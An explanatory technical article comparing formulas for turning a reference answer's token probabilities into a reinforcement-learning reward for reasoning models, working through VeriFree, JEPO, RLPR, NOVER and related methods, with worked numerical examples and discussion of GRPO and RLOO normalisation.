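# Mean token probability, mean log-probability or total log-probability: how to score reasoning by a reference answer

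## What is a reference-answer reward, and how can token probabilities be combined into one?

A reference-answer reward is a training signal for language models that reason in writing before they answer. It scores reasoning by how probable the reasoning makes a reference answer, an answer already known to be good. Training needs only prompts and one reference answer for each, so nobody has to grade the model's own answers.

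A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. A reference answer of 200 tokens therefore has 200 probabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a numerical reward strengthens the better ones, uses one number per attempt, so researchers must combine the 200 probabilities into one number. They have tried adding up the logarithms, averaging the logarithms, averaging the probabilities themselves and multiplying the probabilities together. Those who have compared these methods disagree about which works best.

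### Why a verifier is often missing

In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a reasoning trace (the text before the answer) and then an answer. A verifier, which can be a program or another model, gives the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This suits mathematics with a numerical result and code that comes with tests, but not many other tasks. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point to creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context.

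Answers can be hard to check even outside creative writing. A checker for the answer 8/5 also has to accept 1.6, an example from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A mathematical proof has no short final answer to compare, a case that *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses. Engineers can write rules for more formats, but Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, consider the effort prohibitive for new domains and the task impossible for free-form answers. A second language model can mark the answers instead, but Zhou and colleagues object that it has to be strong, takes up memory throughout training, and makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit.

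Questions with good answers, on the other hand, are plentiful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Native Reasoning Models*, 2026) trained on about 200,000 ordinary instruction-and-response pairs with no expert-written reasoning. The reference answers averaged 416 tokens. Reference-answer rewards are a way to train reasoning on this kind of data.

### The scoring procedure

For each prompt, the model samples a group of reasoning traces, eight in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The training program cuts each trace off where the answer would begin and appends the reference answer. It then runs a single forward pass over the whole text to get the model's probability for each reference token, given the prompt, the trace and the reference tokens before it. A formula combines these probabilities into the trace's reward.

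The pass takes little compute because the model generates nothing in it. *NOVER* (2025), by Wei Liu, Siya Qi and colleagues, reports that scoring takes roughly 5% of total training time. The model scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, so a token late in the answer may get a high probability only because the start of the answer made it predictable.

The reference answer has to be joined to the reasoning trace at a point where the tokens split consistently. Prompts typically ask the model to put its answer inside a pair of tags, and a tokenizer may merge the last bracket of the opening tag with the character that follows, so the same tag can be tokenized differently depending on the answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace just before that bracket, and they found training unstable when they split after the full tag instead. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026)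 adopted the same split point in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*.

In most of these methods, the model being trained scores its own reasoning. *NOVER* instead uses a copy of the model, which the training program moves slightly towards the current model every 100 steps.

### Five ways to combine the probabilities

The reference length n is the number of tokens in the reference answer, and p₁, …, pₙ are their probabilities. In an invented example, the reference has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 after some trace. All logarithms are natural.

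| Combination | Formula | Value for 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −0.916 |
| Mean log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | −0.458 |
| Mean token probability | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.65 |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.40 |
| Geometric-mean probability | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.632 |

Four of the five are transformations of the same quantity, the sequence probability, which is the chance that the model, having written this trace, would go on to produce exactly the reference. Its logarithm is the total log-probability. Dividing that by n gives the mean log-probability, and the exponential of the mean log-probability is the geometric-mean probability. For a fixed reference answer, all four therefore rank a group of traces in the same order. They differ in how far apart they score the traces and in how scores compare across prompts.

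The mean token probability can rank two traces differently from the other four measures. Suppose a second trace changes the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.38. The sequence probability falls from 0.40 to 0.361, and the other three measures in its family also fall, but the mean token probability rises from 0.65 to 0.665. This happens because an average of plain probabilities is much less sensitive to an unlikely token.

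The sequence probability is the model's chance, after a given trace, of passing a strict verifier that accepts only the exact reference string. Zhou and colleagues use this to show that rewarding the sequence probability gives the same gradient, on average, as running that verifier on sampled answers. It also removes the noise from sampling an answer, so the variance of the gradient estimate is never higher. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the total log-probability matches the loss on which language models are pretrained. Yu and colleagues chose the mean token probability because they found products of probabilities too sensitive to small differences such as a synonym.

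### The trace term and the answer term

Training changes the model's parameters so as to raise the expected reward J, the average of the reward R(z) over the traces z that the model samples for a prompt x. The parameters enter J in two places. They determine which traces the model tends to write, and they also determine how probable the reference is once a trace is there. The product rule of calculus accordingly gives a gradient with two parts:

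∇J = E[ R(z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇R(z) ]

Here π(z | x) is the probability of the trace given the prompt, E is the average over sampled traces, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, the direction in which a small change to them raises a quantity fastest. The first part, the trace term, makes traces more likely in proportion to their reward. The second part, the answer term, raises the probability of the reference tokens given the trace. It does this directly, not by trial and error, much as supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers.

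How strongly it does so depends on the combination. The answer term is always a weighted sum of the gradients of log p₁, …, log pₙ, and Wang and colleagues work out the weights. The total log-probability gives every token a weight of 1, whatever the trace. The sequence probability gives every token a weight equal to the sequence probability, and the geometric mean gives every token a weight equal to the geometric mean divided by n. The mean token probability gives token t a weight of pₜ/n, so tokens the model already predicts well get more weight. (The mean log-probability gives every token a weight of 1/n.) In the two-token example, the weights on the first and second tokens are 1 and 1 for the total log-probability, 0.40 and 0.40 for the sequence probability, and 0.40 and 0.25 for the mean token probability.

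Zhou and colleagues warn that a constant weight of 1 on the answer term might teach the model to disregard its own reasoning. Suppose the trace concludes that there are 7 apples left and the correct answer is 6. The answer term still trains the model at full strength to write 6 after reasoning that led to 7. Weighting the term by the sequence probability mostly avoids this, since a bad trace makes the reference unlikely. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it in isolation. However, when the reference is very improbable after every trace, as a long text nearly always is, this weighting almost eliminates the answer term.

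The weight on the answer term is often adjustable. Tang and colleagues multiply the term by a coefficient, between 0 and 0.01 for short mathematical answers and about 1 for longer ones. Other methods drop the term. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) treats the reward as a constant with no gradient, which leaves only the kind of update the trace term makes. Yu and colleagues do the same, and apply their reward to the whole sampled response, including the model's own answer. Their update never trains directly on the reference tokens.

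### Baselines and standardised advantages

Raw rewards make a noisy trace term, so nearly every method first compares each trace with others for the same prompt. Subtracting from the reward any number that does not depend on the trace leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can cut the noise a great deal. The difference is the trace's advantage. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the other traces in the group. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a standardised advantage. Take two traces with sequence probabilities 0.40 and 0.10. Under RLOO their advantages are +0.30 and −0.30 if the reward is the sequence probability, and +1.39 and −1.39 if it is the total log-probability. Under GRPO they are +1 and −1 either way. (With only two traces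 GRPO can give nothing else, ties aside; in larger groups the spacing of the rewards still shows.)

### Which method uses which combination

*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024), by Haolin Chen, Yihao Feng and colleagues, was an early paper to use the total log-probability. Its method, LaTRO, combines the total log-probability with a penalty for traces to which the original model assigns low probability. The methods in the table came later. The no-trace baseline in the table is the score of the same reference answer when the model gets the prompt without any reasoning.

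| Method | Source | What it combines | Baseline and rescaling | Answer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Zhou and colleagues | Sequence probability | RLOO | Yes |
| JEPO | Tang and colleagues | Log of the average sequence probability over a group of traces | Leave-one-out, division by the standard deviation, clipping to ±1 | Yes |
| RLPR | Yu and colleagues | Mean token probability | Gain over the no-trace baseline, clipped to between 0 and 1 | No |
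| NOVER | *NOVER* | Perplexity per reference token, adjusted for trace length | Rank within the group, then GRPO | No |
| NRT-GM | Wang and colleagues | Geometric-mean probability | Gain over the no-trace baseline with losses set to 0, then GRPO | Yes |
| GeneralThinker | Piao and Park | Total log-probability | GRPO, then adjustments for individual trace tokens | No |

The mean log-probability has no row of its own, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues test it alongside the others. Two of the entries need unpacking.

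In JEPO, Tang and colleagues want to raise the logarithm of the model's average probability of producing the reference, taken over every trace it might write. This is hard to estimate, so they raise a lower bound instead. For a single trace, the bound is the total log-probability. For a group, it is the logarithm of the group's average sequence probability, which gets closer to the target as the group grows. The reward then belongs to the group, and a trace's advantage is the drop in that logarithm when the trace is left out. For the earlier traces at 0.40 and 0.10, the average is 0.25. Leaving out the better trace lowers it to 0.10 and leaving out the worse one raises it to 0.40, so the advantages are +0.92 and −0.47 before any rescaling. Plain total log-probability with RLOO gave +1.39 and −1.39, so the group version penalizes the worse trace less. It also splits the answer term between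 the traces in proportion to their sequence probabilities, here 0.8 to 0.2, which partly addresses the worry about the apples.

*NOVER* uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity per token is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability, or equivalently 1 divided by the geometric-mean probability, so lower is better. In the two-token example it is 1.58. *NOVER* also divides the exponent by 1 plus the logarithm of the trace's length in tokens. The stated aim is to reduce perplexity's length bias. If two traces make the reference equally probable, the longer one therefore gets the better score. With a mean log-probability of −0.458, a trace of 100 tokens scores 1.085 and one of 400 tokens scores 1.068. A separate efficiency reward instead favours traces that are both shorter and better than others in the group. The method uses the perplexities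 only to rank traces within the group. It rewards the rank or, for tasks with one objectively correct answer, gives 1 to the best trace and 0 to the rest.

### Labels that do not match

These papers are best compared by their formulas, because their descriptions of rival methods are unreliable. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, describe VeriFree as using the average log-probability, but it uses the sequence probability, with no logarithm and no division by length. The difference is large. For a 400-token reference in which every token has probability 0.9, the mean log-probability is −0.105, while the sequence probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

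Wang and colleagues list Tang and colleagues' method, also called JLB, as plain total log-probability. That describes only the one-trace version, not the group version, which Tang and colleagues found to work better. Zhou and colleagues are also referring to the one-trace version when they criticise the method's constant answer term. Wang and colleagues' trained baselines differ from the originals in other ways too. Wang and colleagues added their own reward stabilisation to every method they reimplemented, and their general scheme attaches an answer term to the mean token probability, which RLPR uses without one.

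Yu and colleagues use "sequence likelihood" both for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the n-th root of their product, and for VeriFree's reward, which has no root. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call NOVER's reward a geometric mean of per-token perplexities. Their arithmetic is correct, but the description leaves out the trace-length factor and the ranking. Tang and colleagues print a misleading formula when explaining the implementation of their own method. It adds up token probabilities inside the logarithm, although the surrounding text and their earlier equations call for the probability of the whole sequence.

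## How does each formula treat a single unlikely token?

Yu and colleagues explain their preference for the mean token probability with a reference answer of three tokens. After one trace the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and after another it gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Only the first token has changed, and only by 0.04. Working out all five rewards gives these values:

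| Reward | First trace | Second trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 | 1.61 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.69 | −1.15 | 0.54 |
| Sequence probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 0.0252 |
| Geometric-mean probability | 0.185 | 0.316 | 0.131 |
| Mean token probability | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.013 |

The rewards are on different scales, so they are easier to compare by how far another token's probability would have to fall to cancel the gain. Under the mean token probability, the middle token's probability would only have to fall from 0.7 to 0.66. Under the other four formulas, it would have to fall to 0.14, because the first token has become five times as likely and, for a given reference, these formulas depend only on the product of the probabilities.

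### When the gap is noise and when it matters

Whether a fivefold jump should count for much depends on the token. Yu and colleagues are concerned with synonyms. If the reference begins with "large" and the trace has been using "big", the model may give "large" a probability of 0.01 or 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues print a similar case, a training question about what type of object the period-luminosity relation is used to determine distances for. The reference answer is "cepheid variable stars", and the trained model reasons correctly but answers "Cepheid variables". A model about to write a capital C probably gives the lower-case spelling a low probability, which lowers the correct trace's score under any formula based on the product of the token probabilities. Long references contain more tokens that depend on style, so their scores have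 more of this noise.

In other references, the unlikely token is the answer itself. Suppose the first token is the 6 in the apples problem and the other two are formatting. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the model five times as likely to answer correctly but barely changes the mean token probability. The paper by Yu and colleagues illustrates a similar case, in which a sampled response wrongly put option A before option B, and the error gave a single token of the reference a much lower probability.

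The five formulas use only token probabilities, so none can distinguish a synonym from a decisive token. One token with a probability near zero drags down the whole geometric mean, so a trace has to help with every token to score well. Wang and colleagues count this as a merit, while Yu and colleagues reject it, because they disagree about whether it is worse to penalize a trace over a synonym or to credit one that misses a decisive token. The mean token probability still gives partial credit when one token is unlikely.

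Using only one phrasing of the reference seems to do little harm when answers are short and mathematical. Zhou and colleagues sampled answers to 12,000 mathematics problems and used a checker to find those equivalent to the reference. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, once with the single reference and once with the full set of equivalent answers. The full set improved results only slightly. However, a paragraph can be phrased in far more ways than a number, so using one phrasing could do more harm for prose.

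### Sensitivity to one token's probability

A reward's sensitivity to token t is its derivative with respect to pₜ, the rate at which the reward rises as that token's probability rises and the others stay fixed. The total log-probability has sensitivity 1/pₜ, because log pₜ is its only term that depends on pₜ. The mean log-probability divides that total by n, so its sensitivity is 1/(n·pₜ). In the mean token probability, pₜ enters as pₜ/n, so the sensitivity is 1/n whatever the value of pₜ. The sequence probability P multiplies pₜ by all the other token probabilities, so its sensitivity is the product of the others, P/pₜ. Differentiating the geometric mean G gives a sensitivity of G/(n·pₜ).

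| Reward | Sensitivity | At 0.01 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 1/pₜ | 100 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Mean log-probability | 1/(n·pₜ) | 33.3 | 0.476 | 0.370 |
| Sequence probability | P/pₜ | 0.63 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Geometric-mean probability | G/(n·pₜ) | 6.16 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Mean token probability | 1/n | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In every row but the last, the reward is 90 times as sensitive to the token at 0.01 as to the token at 0.9. The mean token probability is equally sensitive to all three, and no single token can move it by more than 1/n. This protects it from unlikely tokens that stay unlikely, but some synonyms can still lower it substantially. If a change of wording lowers a style token's probability from 0.7 to 0.07, the three-token mean falls by 0.21, about sixteen times the gain in the original example.

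These sensitivities show how tokens compare within one formula. Training compares traces, and the formulas fall into different groups in that comparison. In an invented example with four traces, the first token of the reference answer has probability 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the trace, while the other two tokens stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The traces' standardised advantages are as follows.

| Reward | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
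|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total or mean log-probability | −1.39 | −0.50 | +0.78 | +1.10 |
| Geometric-mean probability | −1.21 | −0.71 | +0.68 | +1.25 |
| Sequence probability or mean token probability | −0.98 | −0.87 | +0.37 | +1.47 |

The sequence probability and the mean token probability give identical advantages here because both are linear in the one probability that changes. They differ only when several tokens change at once, since the first multiplies the token probabilities and the second averages them. A log reward puts more of its signal into separating bad traces from very bad ones. The traces at 0.01 and 0.05 are 0.89 standard deviations apart under a log reward and 0.11 apart under the other two, while the traces at 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.33 apart under a log reward and 1.10 apart under the other two.

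This weakens one of the arguments for the mean. Yu and colleagues point out that the likelihood can differ tenfold between a trace that gives a token probability 10⁻⁴ and one that gives it 10⁻⁵. But if another trace in the group gives that token 0.5, and the other tokens' probabilities are unchanged, the first two traces both have sequence probabilities near zero and get almost the same advantage. The tenfold gap matters if every trace in the group makes the token unlikely, or if the reward is a logarithm.

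### Weight in the answer term

The same derivatives determine the weights in the answer term. By the chain rule, ∇R is the sum over tokens of the sensitivity times ∇pₜ, and ∇pₜ equals pₜ · ∇log pₜ. The weight on ∇log pₜ is therefore the sensitivity times pₜ. In the first four rows of the sensitivity table, the factor pₜ cancels the 1/pₜ, so those formulas weight all tokens of a reference equally. The mean token probability has a sensitivity of 1/n, so its weight is pₜ/n.

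For the first trace in the example, the weights under the mean token probability are 0.0033, 0.233 and 0.300. The token at 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of the token at 0.01 because the answer term works on the logarithm, and a given step in log pₜ changes pₜ in proportion to its current size. Doubling a probability of 0.01 is a large step in log pₜ but adds only 0.01 to the sum being averaged.

The weight multiplies ∇log pₜ, which itself shrinks as a token becomes certain. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the derivative of log pₜ with respect to the reference token's own logit is 1 − pₜ. Under the total log-probability, the gradient on that logit is 0.99, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three tokens, so it is largest where the model is most wrong. Under the mean token probability, the gradient is pₜ(1 − pₜ)/n, or 0.0033, 0.070 and 0.030. This is largest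 when pₜ is 0.5 and falls towards zero as pₜ approaches 0 or 1. The mean token probability therefore gives most of the gradient to tokens the model already predicts fairly well, and very little to those it gets badly wrong.

RLPR itself has no answer term, so this neglect applies only to the version that Wang and colleagues trained. They also make a criticism that applies to the original. They argue that easy tokens can dominate the mean, so that a trivial or empty trace scores well without helping with the hard tokens. In the first trace of the example, the two easy tokens supply 1.60 of the 1.61 that the formula averages. Subtracting a baseline removes whatever the traces have in common, but a fluctuation of 0.04 in an easy token's probability still counts as much as the fivefold improvement on the hard one.

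### Why the sequence probability vanishes

The sensitivity of the sequence probability to one token's probability is the product of the other tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the reference gets longer. Suppose one trace gives every reference token a probability of 0.90 and a better trace gives every token 0.91.

| Reference length | Sequence probability at 0.90 | At 0.91 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
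| 6 tokens | 0.531 | 0.568 | 0.036 |
| 50 tokens | 0.0052 | 0.0090 | 0.0038 |
| 400 tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At 400 tokens, the better trace has 83 times the other's reward, but the difference between the two rewards is far too small to train on. With RLOO, which VeriFree uses, that difference is the advantage. GRPO would rescale the advantages to +1 and −1 at any length, as long as the computer can still represent the rewards. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sequence probability of a 400-token reference rounds to zero once the geometric-mean token probability falls below about 0.77.

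Standardising seems to recover some of the signal. Wang and colleagues used it when they trained three base models with the sequence probability on their long references. The resulting models averaged 35.2, 45.1 and 48.1 across nine benchmarks, compared with 36.4, 40.0 and 46.0 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that VeriFree failed on long answers.

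### VeriFree's length filter

Zhou and colleagues kept only training examples whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Yu and colleagues present this filter as a remedy for the instability of the likelihood reward, but Zhou and colleagues say they wanted to improve the quality and reliability of the data and to reduce its size. About 61,000 examples remained after they applied this filter and used a language model to screen out poor examples.

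Short answers keep the reward large enough to be useful. In the training run that Zhou and colleagues plot for an 8-billion-parameter model, the average sequence probability is roughly between 0.15 and 0.40. It has a correlation of 0.82 with the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlation is weak evidence that one closely tracks the other.

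The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 adds an experiment without the length filter. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on another group's dataset, which includes longer answers. It scored 63.2 on MMLU-Pro, against 63.5 for the model trained on filtered data. On two harder tests of science and general knowledge, it scored 45.5 against 42.4 (GPQA-Diamond) and 34.5 against 35.1 (SuperGPQA). So the method tolerates longer answers in the training data. It may learn little from them, because an example whose sequence probability is always near zero contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but the model can still learn from the short answers.

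### The variance argument

To prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate is no noisier than an exact-match verifier's, Zhou and colleagues average the verifier's estimate over all the answers the model might give after a trace z. The result is the VeriFree estimate, and the law of total variance then splits the verifier's variance into two parts:

Var(verifier estimate) = E[Var(verifier estimate | z)] + Var(VeriFree estimate)

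The first term on the right is the noise from sampling the answer, which cannot be negative. For the trace with probabilities 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, a verifier would return 1 about 3% of the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree returns 0.0315 every time.

The proof compares the sequence probability only with an exact-match verifier, not with logarithms or the mean token probability. Low variance also doesn't help when the gradient itself is close to zero. With a 400-token reference, the verifier would almost never return a 1, and VeriFree would consistently return a reward close to zero. Yu and colleagues also mention variance when they object to sequence likelihood, but they mean the spread of rewards between traces with minor differences, so the two papers don't contradict each other on this point.

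### How well the mean token probability did in RLPR's tests

Yu and colleagues tested the rewards both for evaluating finished responses and in training. For the evaluation test, they sampled eight responses to each prompt from WebInstruct, a dataset of general questions, and from a mathematics dataset. Human annotators marked each response right or wrong. Among the prompts with both right and wrong responses, the researchers randomly selected 50 from each dataset and ranked the responses to each prompt by reward.

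The measure was the AUC, the chance that a correct response ranks above an incorrect one, where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. A rule-based verifier scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, and a language model trained as a verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69. The mean token probability beat the trained verifier on both datasets, even when computed by a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It also beat sequence likelihood on both.

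AUC depends only on how responses are ranked. For a given prompt, the four formulas based on the product always rank them the same way, so the result counts against all four. It supports the view that unlikely tokens sometimes make these formulas misrank responses. The test used 100 prompts and did not break the results down by reference length, so it cannot show whether this holds for answers of several hundred tokens. It also cannot show whether the size of the gaps between rewards is harmful, the issue the three-token example illustrates.

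The training test was an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a method and keeps the rest the same. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 77,000 non-mathematical prompts. They evaluated it on TheoremQA, which requires applying scientific theorems, and on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

| Qwen2.5-7B | TheoremQA | Minerva |
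|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| RLPR with mean token probability | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| RLPR with sequence likelihood instead | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| VeriFree, as run by Yu and colleagues | 47.6 | 49.0 |

Replacing RLPR's mean token probability with sequence likelihood lowered its score by 21.9 points on TheoremQA and 22.3 on Minerva. Removing either of RLPR's other two components lowered each score by less than 3 points. But the model trained with sequence likelihood ended up worse than it started, which suggests that training broke down. VeriFree also uses sequence likelihood, with short references, an answer term and RLOO, and it improved the same base model on both tests, so sequence likelihood need not cause this.

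It is also unclear which formula the ablation tested, because Yu and colleagues use "sequence likelihood" for both the plain product of the token probabilities and its n-th root. They define the rejected reward with the root, but in discussing the ablation they say that a token probability of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵ changes the reward tenfold, which is true only of the plain product. With the root, the reward would change by a factor of 2.15 for a three-token answer and 1.12 for a twenty-token answer. In the description published with their code, they write only "naive likelihood", which could mean either formula. Neither formula is the mean log-probability, so the 22-point loss is not evidence against that reward.

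Wang and colleagues compared the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean directly, and the geometric mean scored higher on average over nine benchmarks: 37.3 against 35.7 on Llama-3.2-3B, 47.0 against 43.7 on Mistral-7B and 54.9 against 50.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. Both versions had an answer term, so part of the gap may come from the pₜ/n weighting that RLPR avoids. The gain also does not seem to come from the hard tokens, although the argument for the geometric mean predicts that it would. On the reference tokens that a fine-tuned model was most uncertain about, neither reward raised the probability noticeably above that model's.

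## When does dividing by the reference length change the update?

The total log-probability is the mean log-probability multiplied by n, the reference length. The training program scores every trace for a prompt on the same reference answer, so n is the same for the whole group. If two traces differ by 0.1 in the mean, they differ by 0.1 × n in the total. The two rewards therefore rank the traces in the same order and space them in the same proportions. The mean token probability can rank two traces in the opposite order, as it did in the two-token example.

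Across prompts, however, n varies. Training on the mean log-probability is equivalent to training on the total with each prompt weighted by 1/n, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the division this way. The weights matter whenever gradients from different prompts conflict, because all prompts share the same parameters. If a model could learn each prompt separately, the weights would not affect which traces it ended up preferring. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards before using them, and GRPO's rescaling removes the factor n.

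### The factor n in each algorithm

This example uses an invented batch of two prompts with two traces each. One prompt's reference has 10 tokens and the other's has 400. For both prompts, the reference's mean log-probability is −0.5 given one trace and −0.4 given the other. (We assume equal gaps, though the gap in the mean may shrink as references get longer.) The table gives the number that multiplies the better trace's gradient in the trace term.

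| Algorithm | Mean, 10 tokens | Mean, 400 tokens | Total, 10 tokens | Total, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | −0.4 | −0.4 | −4 | −160 |
| RLOO | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 | +40 |
| GRPO | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| REINFORCE++ | +1 | +1 | +0.99 | −0.76 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | +1 | +1 | +0.04 | +1.41 |

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward in the group by 400 multiplies both quantities by 400, so the advantages stay the same. Yu and colleagues therefore call length normalisation "redundant for GRPO". GeneralThinker, which pairs GRPO with the total log-probability, would get the same standardised advantages from the mean log-probability.

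In practice, the cancellation is only approximate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, write GRPO's formula with a small constant added to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. Suppose the constant is 0.0001 and, for a 400-token reference, the mean log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.0001 across traces. The constant then halves the advantages. The total log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.04, so adding the constant makes almost no difference.

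*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) does not divide RLOO's advantages by anything that depends on the rewards. With the total log-probability, the trace term is therefore 40 times as large for the 400-token prompt as for the 10-token prompt. The RLOO loss in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) averages over all prompts and traces in the batch, and no later step evens out this difference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO for every reward except JEPO's, so the two log rewards in their experiments weight prompts differently.

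Plain REINFORCE, from which RLOO derives, also keeps the factor. Ahmadian and colleagues mention one common baseline for it, a moving average of all rewards during training. This baseline works poorly with the total log-probability, because nearly every trace would score far below the average when the reference is long and far above it when the reference is short. The expected gradient would stay the same, but the gradient estimates would be very noisy.

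REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch, which Hu and colleagues say typically holds 1,024 samples or more. The basic version subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A second version, for complex reasoning, subtracts each group's own average first. Both versions divide every prompt's advantages by the same standard deviation, so the 40-fold difference between the two prompts remains. Long references also largely determine that standard deviation. In the second version, scoring by total log-probability gives a batch standard deviation of 14.1, nearly all from the 400-token prompt, and the short prompt's advantages shrink to ±0.04.

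In the basic version, scoring by total log-probability gives both traces for the long reference negative advantages (−1.21 and −0.76), while both traces for the short one get about +0.98 or +0.99. These advantages mostly reflect which prompt a trace belongs to. This effect averages out over many samples but adds a lot of noise. Yu and colleagues suggest that length normalisation "could be crucial" for REINFORCE++, and the formulas support that suggestion.

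Hu and colleagues report that the second version averaged 24.1, against 22.6 for GRPO, on several mathematics benchmarks where the model could use Python. The rewards came from checking answers, so they had the same scale for every prompt. The scale of total log-probabilities varies between prompts, so this result gives little reason to combine them with batch-wide normalisation.

### Dropping the standard deviation

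The cancellation in GRPO depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation, and some researchers have stopped doing this. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so a reward that exceeds the group average by the same amount counts five times as much on the harder question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that GRPO with large groups in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p.

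Dr. GRPO, the alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, subtracts the group average without rescaling the result. For a group of G traces, its advantages are (G − 1)/G times those of RLOO, so they keep the full factor of n.

Another problem with dividing by the standard deviation is that tiny differences between traces get as much weight as large ones. This should be worse for log-probabilities than for a verifier's scores. If a verifier gives every response in a group the same score, all the advantages are zero. Log-probabilities almost never tie exactly, so GRPO scales up the differences between traces even when they are only noise. Hu and colleagues warn that the advantage explodes when all rewards in a group are similar, because the standard deviation approaches zero. But the advantage stays bounded, because the distance from the average shrinks as well. In a group of eight, no standardised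 advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65.

One reason to keep the division, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that dropping it reduces the weight of questions the model rarely answers correctly, which may be valuable to learn from. Even so, practice has moved somewhat towards dropping it. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used unscaled group-mean advantages in the first two of three reinforcement learning runs for a small mathematics model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division raised scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. Without the division, rewarding the total log-probability also gives long references more weight.

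### What still depends on n under GRPO

GRPO standardises the advantages in the trace term but doesn't rescale the answer term. For a 400-token reference, the token weights in the answer term add up to 400 under the total log-probability and 1 under the mean, while typical standardised advantages are around 1 in both cases. Dividing by n therefore makes imitation of the reference 400 times weaker relative to the trace term. With RLOO, dividing by n scales both terms equally, so their balance doesn't change.

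This complicates Wang and colleagues' comparisons. They standardise the advantages in the trace term for every reward, but according to their equations, the weights in the answer term still come from each reward's own formula. For a 416-token reference, the average length in their data, these weights add up to 416 with the total log-probability and to less than 1 with the geometric mean. Since the two rewards rank traces identically, much of any difference between the trained models could come from the answer term. An adjustable coefficient, like the one in JEPO, can restore the balance between the two terms for one reference length but not for all lengths at once.

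Dividing by the reference length also matters when there are rewards for format or trace length, because the program adds them before it standardises. Suppose that, for a 400-token reference, one trace has a mean log-probability of −0.4 but breaks the required format, while another has −0.5 and earns a format bonus of 1. The well-formatted trace ranks higher with the mean (+0.5 against −0.4) but lower with the total (−199 against −160), and GRPO preserves the ranking in either case.

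Kwiatkowski and colleagues faced this question of scale when trying to stop traces from getting too short. They penalised a trace by a fixed amount for every token it fell below a minimum length. To set the amount, they divided the rise in reward over the first 40 training steps by the fall in average trace length, separately for each algorithm, model and dataset. This fits the penalty to the typical size of each reward, but under the total log-probability it is still relatively mild for long references and harsh for short ones. Wang and colleagues teach the format through a separate loss on the markers that open and close the trace, so n does not affect the size of that loss relative to the standardised advantages.

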